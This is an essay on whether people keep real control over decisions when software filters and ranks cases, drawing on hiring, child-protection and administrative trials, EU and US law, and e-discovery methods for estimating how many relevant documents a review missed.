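Deferring to software can improve decisions if the software provides good information. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in real hiring for junior technical jobs. An AI system interviewed candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rated their skills. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates completed the interview, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to a recruiter who saw the AI's report or to one who didn't. Both kinds of recruiter saw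 the CV and an automated CV score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them.

Candidates chosen with the report passed that interview 46% of the time, against 29% for the others. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. A second experiment made the AI interview part of a normal application process and found a 20-point gain among 70 finalists. That result was less certain, because differences at least that large came up about 15% of the time when the finalists were randomly reshuffled between the two groups. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics made both estimates larger and statistically significant. Two of the paper's four authors have ties to the company that runs the platform, and the study has no data on how well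 people performed once hired.

These results are consistent with Wilson's. Recruiters who saw the report chose people whose CV scores were 5.6 points lower on average but whose skill ratings were much better, so they too followed the information they were shown, but it was more useful. The automated CV score was poor at separating strong candidates. About a fifth of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings.

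The pass rate measures the quality of the shortlist, so it is closer to precision than recall. It can't show how many suitable people the recruiters left out, because the hiring manager never met them. In the second experiment, about three-quarters of the 25,536 applicants invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have chosen these applicants, but in practice didn't consider them. Candidates who seemed likely to pass were about as likely to drop out as similar candidates who didn't seem likely to pass, so the process may have lost many suitable applicants while still filling its 35 places with better ones. That loss may matter more to the applicants than to an employer with one vacancy.

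### Judging before seeing the score

One way to reduce deference is to have people record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who gave a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore helps when the software is misleading, but can hurt when the software is better than the reviewer.

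It also takes more time, because people have to read each item properly before they get any help, and it doesn't help with items below the cutoff. For the grant evaluators, an easier option might be to mix some unflagged proposals into the pile without saying which they are. Evaluators could then no longer assume that the software had marked every proposal in the pile for rejection.

### Changing the order

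Epstein and colleagues tried to counter a biased order either by warning people about it or by alternating results that favoured each candidate. A banner warning that the results favoured a named candidate reduced the increase in that candidate's votes from 39.0% to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result, showing which candidate it favoured, reduced the increase to 13.8%, and people spent more time on lower results. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely, which is almost true by design, since neither candidate then dominates the top. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of people who noticed the bias without a warning shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest.

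Warnings like these require somebody to know which way the ranking leans, and anyone who knows that could usually fix the ranking instead. Alternation requires two clearly defined sides, which a pile of job applications doesn't have. Reviewers can use random order without knowing the bias or defining sides. In testimony to the US Senate, Epstein (2023) described an experiment in which people first searched for simple facts and found the answers at random places in the list. Biased political results then influenced them less, presumably because they had stopped assuming that the best answer comes first.

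Shuffling a whole pile would lose the benefit of ranking. Shuffling only the top items that a reviewer has time for keeps it, as long as the reviewer reads all of them. A hiring committee could also give each member a different order, so that no applicant comes last for everyone.

### Showing near-ties as ties

A numbered list makes the 50th candidate look better than the 51st, even if the software can barely distinguish between them. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) replaced a hiring platform's single ranking with "rank sets", which give the probability that a candidate belongs at each place in the list.

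To calculate the rank sets, the researchers hid random parts of a candidate's profile, had the software score the rest, and repeated this to get a range of scores for each candidate. They then drew one score at random from each candidate's range, ranked all the candidates, and repeated this many times. A candidate who came 40th in some draws and 300th in others has a wide rank set. Sorting candidates by their average rank gives a new order, and the spread of a candidate's ranks shows how far to trust their position in it.

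Nair and colleagues tested the method on 16 job listings, assuming 1,000 candidates for each and a recruiter who looks at 50. Most candidates were indistinguishable. Judging by the similarity scores they report, the usual top 50 and the new top 50 typically shared only about 13 people. For five listings the overlap was five people or fewer, and for one it was zero. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 1,000 would share two or three. They conclude that the candidates a single score puts near the top "can be arbitrary".

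Hiding part of a profile may remove the qualification that makes someone suitable, so a candidate whose score drops sharply may still be an excellent choice. The true order of these candidates is unknown, so nobody can tell from the overlap figures which list was better. In a simulation with a known true order, averaging the ranks recovered that order more accurately from noisy scores. This supports the method where errors are random, but averaging wouldn't correct a model that consistently underrates people with unusual careers.

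Rank sets help reviewers at the cutoff. If candidates 40 to 90 are effectively tied, a recruiter could read all of them, or pick some at random, instead of stopping at 50 because the list on the screen ends there. Nair and colleagues' prototype partly supports this with a second table of candidates whose results are uncertain. They showed it to 30 recruiters, human resources specialists and policy makers, who liked the idea but said they usually make these decisions under time pressure. One said recruiters might hold the software's uncertainty against the candidates in the second table. The researchers have not yet tested whether the display changes whom recruiters choose.

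## Whether a human final decision gives human control

Organisations that use filters and rankers often say that people remain in control because a person makes the final decision. That argument has four premises. The items that matter must reach the person. The person must judge them on their merits instead of deferring to the software. The person must have the time to do this and the authority to reject the software's suggestions. And when the person gets something wrong, somebody who can correct the mistake must find out about it.

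If any of these fails, a person can sign every decision without having much control over the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter opens the top 50 applications and disagrees with the software about 10 of them. The recruiter has changed the result for 1% of the applicants and knows nothing about the other 950, even though overriding the software on 20% of the opened applications looks like healthy independence.

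### What oversight policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them.

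A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can have someone approve whatever the software produces. Giving officials real discretion doesn't reliably help either, because people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions worse. Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right.

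The policies that require meaningful involvement expect officials to be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Yet the judges already had the power to disagree. Explanations of a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

Green also objects that a human check makes a bad system look safe and shifts blame to the people operating it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

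He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Green proposes requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that staff can oversee it. The evidence would start with laboratory tests on ordinary people, followed by tests on practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would then monitor how staff used the algorithm. Green would ban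 some uses outright, including facial recognition by police.

His survey defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. That definition fits a judge looking at a defendant's risk score, but a filter never shows anyone most items, so no one judges its decisions about them as it makes them. His alternative works better for filters, because a council could refuse to approve one until the agency had estimated how many relevant items the filter withheld.

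### A trial with child-protection teams

Much of Green's evidence comes from laboratory experiments and criminal justice. Trials in child protection are more encouraging. In *Better Together?* (2025, latest version February 2026), Grimon and Mills studied a large county in Colorado where a team of about five social workers reviews each report of a child who may be at risk and decides whether to send an investigator. The team sends one for about 30% of reports.

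The researchers randomly divided families into two groups. For one group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the other group, the same screen showed no score. The trial covered 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals over 17 months, and the researchers tracked the children's later hospital visits across the state.

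The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The team heard the full account of the call before anyone looked up the score. Workers could ignore the score, and their training warned them not to base a decision on it alone. They recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores went on to have about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children, compared with about 17 in the other group. This is a reduction of 21%, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% reduction.

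An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them. Other ways of combining them also showed a fall, with p-values of up to 0.10. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

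### Why teams did better without following the scores

Teams with access to the scores chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more children overall or investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children the teams decided not to visit also had slightly less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this result was less certain. That comparison is especially useful because it checks the cases the teams set aside.

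One reason not to follow the score is that it predicts risk, while the team has to decide whether a visit would help. Investigators had already looked into 30% of the highest-scoring children during the previous year, so another visit might have added little. A new complaint about a family with a long history also might not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

The score may have helped by summarising a long and messy record, leaving the team more time to consider what had changed. With the score available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

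Counting words is an indirect way to study attention, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to think about a family's history. Still, their explanation fits how the work was divided, with the software summarising old records and the team supplying what the software lacked. They also estimate that teams using the score did better than the score would have done alone, but this estimate comes from modelling because the trial could not legally let the algorithm decide.

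The score may also have corrected some of the teams' own errors. Without the score, they investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other low-risk children, but with it the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

### When workers follow, ignore or correct a score

Supervisors in Northampton County responded more directly to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the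 researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

Later reports are a weaker measure of harm than hospital records, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling. Even so, both trials suggest that a score can improve decisions while people keep their discretion.

A score can also make little difference. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions made in one county's morning meetings, where staff could see scores, with those made in the afternoon, when a technical limitation prevented the computer system from displaying them. Using about 130,000 observations, it found that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones, and that the score's influence faded over time. These modest results don't appear to be promotional, even though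 Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.

Recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, help explain why a score might have little influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 referrals. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to say that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

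These workers didn't automatically accept the software's scores, but ignoring a score doesn't mean they judged it well. A worker who can always say that the algorithm lacks context can dismiss a correct warning as easily as a false one.

A software fault more directly tested whether people notice mistakes. For a period, a tool used at a child-maltreatment hotline showed call workers some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also much smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been with the algorithm alone. Green mentions earlier work by the same researchers as an exception to the general pattern of people overriding algorithms badly.

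The workers presumably noticed that some scores didn't fit what they knew about the family. The fault happened during real work rather than in a planned experiment, and they didn't necessarily catch every error. But the case suggests that people with their own source of information can sometimes correct a mistaken score.

### What managers in Peru knew

Authority matters because people may know things that the software doesn't. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, legal analysts prepare sanctions against companies that break environmental rules. Managers normally decide which analyst handles each case, and a case can expire if the analyst takes too long. A trial at the agency tested what happened when managers could no longer use what they knew to assign cases.

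In 2023 the agency randomly gave 56 of 95 analysts a list of cases from an algorithm instead of one from a manager. The algorithm used estimates of how complex and urgent each case was and how long each stage would take, and it spread the work more evenly. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that analysts with lists from managers finished about 40% of their cases on time, and that the rate was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with lists from the algorithm. Fines and appeals were similar in the two groups.

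The evidence for a difference is weak. The estimate was 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, before adjusting for the characteristics of the analysts and cases. With the adjustment, it was close to conventional significance, and a test that reshuffled the assignments gave a p-value of 0.07. The managers also had fewer analysts to assign than usual, which may have allowed them to take more care.

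Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they knew which analysts wrote well, which worked reliably under pressure and which understood a particular industry. The algorithm had no good data on these qualities. The managers could give the hardest cases to experienced analysts. Many of the analysts were new temporary staff, so such differences probably mattered more than usual.

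The algorithm also suggested completion dates, which the agency displayed for randomly chosen cases. Displaying the dates left analysts free to organise their own work and increased timely completion by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. The trial did not test letting managers see and change the algorithm's list, which many oversight policies envisage. It is therefore evidence against replacing the managers with this algorithm, but it doesn't rule out giving them its advice.

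### The cases that nobody gets to judge

In the child-protection studies, the software added information but withheld none, and people could see every referral that came to them, whatever its score. The studies therefore support the claims that people can judge cases on their merits and depart from a score when they have the time and authority. They provide little evidence on whether people keep control when software chooses which cases they see.

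Grimon and Mills discuss the Colorado score using the example of a child with no history of contact with child protection and a clear new allegation of sexual abuse. State law requires an investigation, but the score would probably be low because it uses the family's history and doesn't take the allegation into account. In the trial this did no harm, since the team heard the allegation and could send an investigator. With the same model and staff, the system would have been much more dangerous if the software had passed on only referrals with scores above 10, because the team might never have heard about the child.

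Even without a filter, some referrals never reach a team. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a hotline supervisor settled about a quarter of calls after consulting a colleague. A person made those decisions too, but an auditor who looked only at the team meetings would miss them.

The trials also favoured human judgement in other ways. Colorado's teams discussed each referral, often for several minutes, and had to agree on a decision. They had information that the algorithm lacked and heard it before seeing the score. A recruiter working alone and quickly through 300 CVs has few of these advantages, and the ranker may already have used everything on the CV.

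### Whether mistakes come back

Wrong decisions not to investigate are hard to detect, much like a filter's omissions. In Colorado, families that the teams decide not to visit often never learn that anyone reported them. A child in one of these families may later need hospital treatment, but the teams don't see medical records directly.

The Colorado trial shows that an agency relying only on its own records could miss evidence that a tool helps. When teams had the score, new reports to child protection about the same children fell by about 5%, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. The clearer evidence of improvement came from hospital records, which the researchers themselves had to obtain and link to the children.

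Appeals reveal only some mistakes. In Peru, a company can challenge a fine it considers unfair, but it has no reason to complain if the case against it expires. Wrongly rejected job applicants have a reason to complain, but they may not know that software ranked them or how far down the list the recruiter read. Green makes a similar point about laws that let people request a human review after an automated decision. People have to know about this right and use it, and the decision may already have harmed them by then.

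### The legal tests in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Official guidance that Green cites says token human involvement isn't enough to avoid the rule. The UK's data protection regulator, for instance, says a decision isn't exempt from Article 22 just because somebody has "rubber-stamped" it.

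In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that people could otherwise lose the rule's protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

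Under the judgment, the score's influence matters more than who announces the result. By the same logic, a recruiter who opens only the 50 highest-ranked applications draws strongly on the ranking, at least for applicants ranked lower. The ruling concerned credit scores, however, and it is uncertain how courts will apply it to ranked lists. They would also have to decide how much influence counts as strong. Comparing people's choices with and without the software, as Wilson and colleagues did for CV screening, would help measure that influence.

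The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules for uses it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover much of what people need to judge a case and disagree with the software. They don't specifically require anyone to check what the system has withheld, although it is hard to understand a filter's limits without knowing how much it misses.

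The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs certain limited tasks, such as preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. The Act's introductory notes give indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparatory work.

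Searching is a difficult case for human control because a search can determine what people later assess, as it did for the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study.

The exception is unlikely to help most companies that sell CV rankers. It never applies to a listed system that profiles people, and EU law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A program that scores applicants on their fit for a job probably meets that definition, even if its maker describes the ranking as preparatory.

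These rules for hiring tools do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force that July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply to the listed uses, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

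### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, raises a similar dispute about who makes the decision. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the plaintiff's allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. If he is right, the people who were supposed to judge his applications never received them.

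Job applicants are suing Workday over hiring decisions, but in a court filing from 10 November 2026 it describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores, but the American case is about discrimination and doesn't depend on a right to a human decision. As lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants are trying to show that the tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability, and their legal theory may not require proof that anyone intended this.

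Three features of the software are in dispute. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, one compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advert, another rates how well an application matches the job, and a third searches for past applicants who might suit a current vacancy. The third could leave people out without rejecting them, by failing to find them in the search. Workday says that its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that most customers have never used the skills comparison.

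The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's early attempts to have the case dismissed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. The applicants asked in September 2026 to bring broader claims on behalf of everyone affected. Workday opposed that request in November and asked the judge to break up the age group. She is due to hear arguments about the broader claims in March 2027.

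Workday also says that each customer chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them. If so, human control may vary between employers. One might read every application and give the rating little weight, while another might read only the highest-rated ones. The proposed class includes people the tools ranked or scored as well as those they rejected, so it could include applicants to both employers.

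## Estimating what was missed by sampling

Arguments about who really makes a decision often depend on how many relevant items the software kept from people, which nobody has measured. Reading everything the software set aside would defeat the purpose of using it, but people can estimate the number by reading a random sample of those items. Lawyers have worked out the methods in the most detail, because each side in a lawsuit searches its own files and the other side can't check them directly.

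### The elusion test

An elusion test estimates how many relevant items remain in the set-aside pile. ACEDS gives an invented example of a company with five million documents. Using continuous active learning, its reviewers read a million of them, mark 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and leave the other four million unread.

Once the reviewers have stopped, someone draws 2,000 documents at random from the four million, giving each document the same chance of selection. A lawyer reads all 2,000 and finds 40 that are relevant. Three short calculations turn that count into an estimate of recall:

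elusion rate = relevant items in the sample ÷ sample size = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

missed items = elusion rate × set-aside items = 0.02 × 4,000,000 = 80,000

recall = items marked relevant ÷ (items marked relevant + missed items) = 250,000 ÷ 330,000 = 76%

Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p, measured in a sample of n items, is:

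p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the formula gives an elusion rate between 1.4% and 2.6%, which means about 55,500 to 104,500 missed documents and a recall between 71% and 82%. If auditors drew many samples this way and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When the sample contains only a few relevant items, the formula is unreliable and auditors need an exact method, which most statistical software includes.

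Lawyers often choose the sample size by setting a margin of error in advance. O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 documents as a typical size, which corresponds to a margin of about two percentage points. (Their paper says 2.5 points, but that would need only about 1,540 documents.) This margin applies to the elusion rate, so it does not mean that recall is known to within two points. The standard calculation assumes the worst case, a pile that is half relevant, so the real margin is usually smaller. With an elusion rate of 0.5%, it would be about 0.3 points.

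Even that can leave recall very uncertain. In a pile of four million documents, 0.3 percentage points is roughly 11,000 documents. If the reviewers had found only 10,000 relevant documents, an estimated elusion rate of 0.5% would put recall between about 24% and 53%.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

Suppose the lawyer reads the 2,000 documents and finds none that are relevant. The formula then gives an elusion rate of 0% with no margin of error. That can't be right, because a sample from a pile with few relevant documents will often include none of them. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance of finding none in n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

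An auditor who finds no relevant documents in a random sample of 2,000 can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.15% of the pile is relevant. In a pile of four million, that could still mean up to about 6,000 missed documents.

If the reviewers found 250,000 relevant documents and missed 6,000, recall would be 98%. If they found only 2,000, recall could be as low as 25%. The simple calculation gives 100% in both cases. To show that recall was at least 75% in the second case, the lawyer would have to read about 18,000 set-aside documents without finding a single relevant one, which would take 60 days at 300 documents a day.

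A sample of 2,000 documents measures the elusion rate about as well in a pile of four million as in a pile of 100,000. O'Halloran and colleagues object that such a sample is a negligible part of a large collection, but the fraction matters less than they suggest. However, the same upper limit of 0.15% allows for up to 150 missed documents in the smaller pile and up to 6,000 in the larger one.

### Sampling what the reviewers rejected

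An elusion sample comes only from the unread pile, so it misses any relevant documents among the 750,000 that the reviewers in the ACEDS example rejected.

Stratified sampling can estimate both the relevant documents that reviewers wrongly marked irrelevant and those that nobody read. The auditor divides the collection into groups, draws a random sample from each, scales each result up to the size of its group and adds the results together. The version that lawyers cite most comes from an American antitrust case, In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation (No. 1:16-cv-08637, Northern District of Illinois). *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, issued in 2018 by Magistrate Judge Gilbert, required each side to sample 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. Maura Grossman, who co-invented continuous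 active learning, served as special master, an expert whom a court appoints to help manage a case.

Under the order, the party mixes the 3,000 documents together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without knowing which group it came from or how anyone had labelled it. This is what blind review means here. ACEDS applies the same sample sizes to its invented example:

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Unread | Total |
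|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

The process found 225,000 of an estimated 605,000 relevant documents, so its recall was 37%, about half the 76% from the elusion test. (ACEDS's table misprints the total as 530,000, but its calculation uses the correct figure.)

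The interval of 71% to 82% around the first estimate did not reflect this error, because it accounted for random sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. A larger sample from the unread pile would only have narrowed the interval around the same wrong number. The stratified estimate has an interval of about 35% to 40%.

The example is severe because 40% of the documents the reviewers rejected are relevant. Even if only 5% were relevant, recall would be 66%, still 10 points below the elusion-based figure.

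Each sample has to be scaled by the size of its group. Pooling the 3,000 documents without scaling would give a misleading recall of 65% (the reviewers had found 450 of the 690 relevant ones). A simple random sample of the whole collection avoids this error because every document has the same chance of selection. But with 3,000 documents, its margin of error in this example would be about five points, compared with 2.6 for the stratified sample.

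Mixing the groups probably also makes the reader more alert. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear, and only 2% of the documents in the unread sample are relevant, compared with 23% in the mixed sample. With a mixed sample, the reader also can't assume that somebody has already ruled a document out.

Auditors can also divide the unread documents by the ranker's score and sample more heavily just below the cutoff, where missed documents are most likely. They still need to sample some from the bottom of the ranking, because if the ranker scored a whole type of document too low, such as spreadsheets, most of the missed documents may be there.

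Even a stratified sample measures end-to-end recall only if it covers the documents excluded at every stage. Sampling under the Broiler Chicken order begins with the documents left after any keyword search, on the assumption that someone has already established that collection's completeness. If the keyword search had captured only half of the relevant documents, which ACEDS considers a generous estimate, end-to-end recall in the example would fall from 37% to about 19%. Measuring that loss requires another sample of the documents the search excluded.

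### The Irish study

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of test during the Irish insurance lawsuit, using 169,000 of the 300 million documents. They grouped the defendant's 55 requests into ten topics. Ten barristers, working at commercial rates, reviewed the documents for each topic twice, once with Grossman and Cormack's continuous active learning tool and once with a leading commercial tool.

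For six topics, an independent reviewer then judged a stratified sample without seeing the earlier labels. The lawsuit was settled before the researchers could do this for the other four. They also ran elusion tests on the commercial tool's results, with the original barristers reading each sample first and an independent reviewer reading it again. These are the estimates of recall for the commercial tool:

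| Topic | Blind stratified sample | Elusion test, original barristers | Same elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance reserves | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| The defendant's audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Dealings with another entity | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| Loans and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

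When the original barristers did the review, the elusion test gave recall estimates 16 to 36 points higher than the blind sample for five of the six topics, and 14 points lower for the sixth, underwriting. Replacing the barristers with an independent reviewer didn't remove the discrepancies. If the blind sample was right, one of the resulting estimates was 51 points too high and another was 15 points too low.

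The results for the other tool also suggest that the elusion estimates were too optimistic. On insurance reserves, 94% recall implies that the collection contained about 14,000 relevant documents, but the barristers using Grossman and Cormack's tool had marked about 19,000 as relevant. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but more than a quarter would have to be wrong for the elusion estimate to be accurate.

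On loans and guarantees, the recall estimate depended on very few documents. If the elusion sample had the usual 2,395 documents, the reported figures imply that the barristers considered about two of them relevant and the independent reviewer about 24. That difference lowered the estimated recall from 91% to 40%.

The researchers had an interest in the results. Three worked at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Ireland, and the other two were Grossman and Cormack, of the University of Waterloo. Grossman and Cormack's tool performed better on every topic where the comparison was complete, and the researchers wanted to convince the court that it was no worse than the one the defendant was using. Grossman had also helped to create the stratified test that the paper recommends, and the researchers thank a law firm, the Maples Group, for its support. These interests give more reason to doubt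 the comparison between the tools than the comparison between the tests, which used the same reviews by the same barristers. But the blind estimates still depend on an independent reviewer's view of what was relevant, and another reviewer might have produced different figures.

### The Redgrave study

A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave also found a large gap between an elusion test and a blind sample. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that a document was relevant only if it showed that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not if it merely mentioned opioids or sales.

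One review used a generative AI tool and took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. In the other, 24 people spent 1,123 hours working with active learning software. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole population, without seeing any earlier labels, and judged 73 relevant. The generative AI review had found 88% of these and the human team 64%, although the team's own elusion test had indicated that it had found 100% of the relevant documents.

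Both of the team's figures can be correct. Its reviewers had marked some relevant documents as irrelevant, which removed them from the pile that the elusion test sampled. The software also trained on these wrong labels, which may have lowered the ranking of similar documents. Scaled up, the expert's sample suggests that the team missed about 1,200 relevant documents in total.

The recall estimates depend on just 73 relevant documents, so they are less precise than you might expect from a sample of 1,000. The 95% intervals for recall are about 53% to 74% for the team and 78% to 93% for the AI review.

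The AI review also sent more irrelevant documents forward. In a summary on Conventus Law, Robert Keeling, who co-wrote the study, gives its precision as 29%, against 39% for the team. Of the documents that the AI treated as irrelevant, 1% were in fact relevant, compared with 3% for the team. The team's 3% still amounted to more than a third of all the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack also dispute the comparison of the two reviews, but their objection doesn't affect the gap between the team's 100% and 64%.

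The expert was fallible too. After the blind review, the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that it had considered relevant and he had not. He changed his mind about ten of them. If he was right, he had originally missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that no second expert checked these changes, so the AI's reasoning may have misled the expert. The researchers also never showed him arguments for dropping documents he had marked as relevant. If the ten are counted as relevant, the AI's recall barely changes, at 89%, and the team's is between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

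Keeling is a co-managing partner of Redgrave and advises clients on discovery. Relativity makes both tools, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study as independent without saying who paid for it. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes Cimplifi as a neutral participant that supported the study, hosted the documents and carried out the human review, but Cimplifi sells review services that use this kind of technology. Its reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, which makes their work more realistic, but the 64% describes one team on one difficult task. Other teams using active learning might do better or worse.

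### What courts have required

At least two American courts have imposed the Broiler Chicken samples on companies that proposed something simpler. One is the northern California court handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber. According to ACEDS, whose writer advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, the court rejected Uber's plan to use only an elusion sample and required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the same three groups. ACEDS gives this order the other case's docket number, but JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* lists the Uber litigation as No. 23-md-03084. In June 2025 the court also let Uber check samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to see whether their lawyers had judged its relevance properly.

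The other case is In re Insulin Pricing Litigation (No. 23-md-3080, District of New Jersey). Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits, wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of its validation sample. Judge Rukhsanah Singh ruled in April 2025 that leaving them out could make the recall figure unreliable, and ordered the Broiler Chicken method, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*. Express Scripts won on several other points. It didn't have to commit to a stopping rule in advance, needed only a non-binding target of at least 70% recall, and didn't yet have to reveal which group each sampled document came from.

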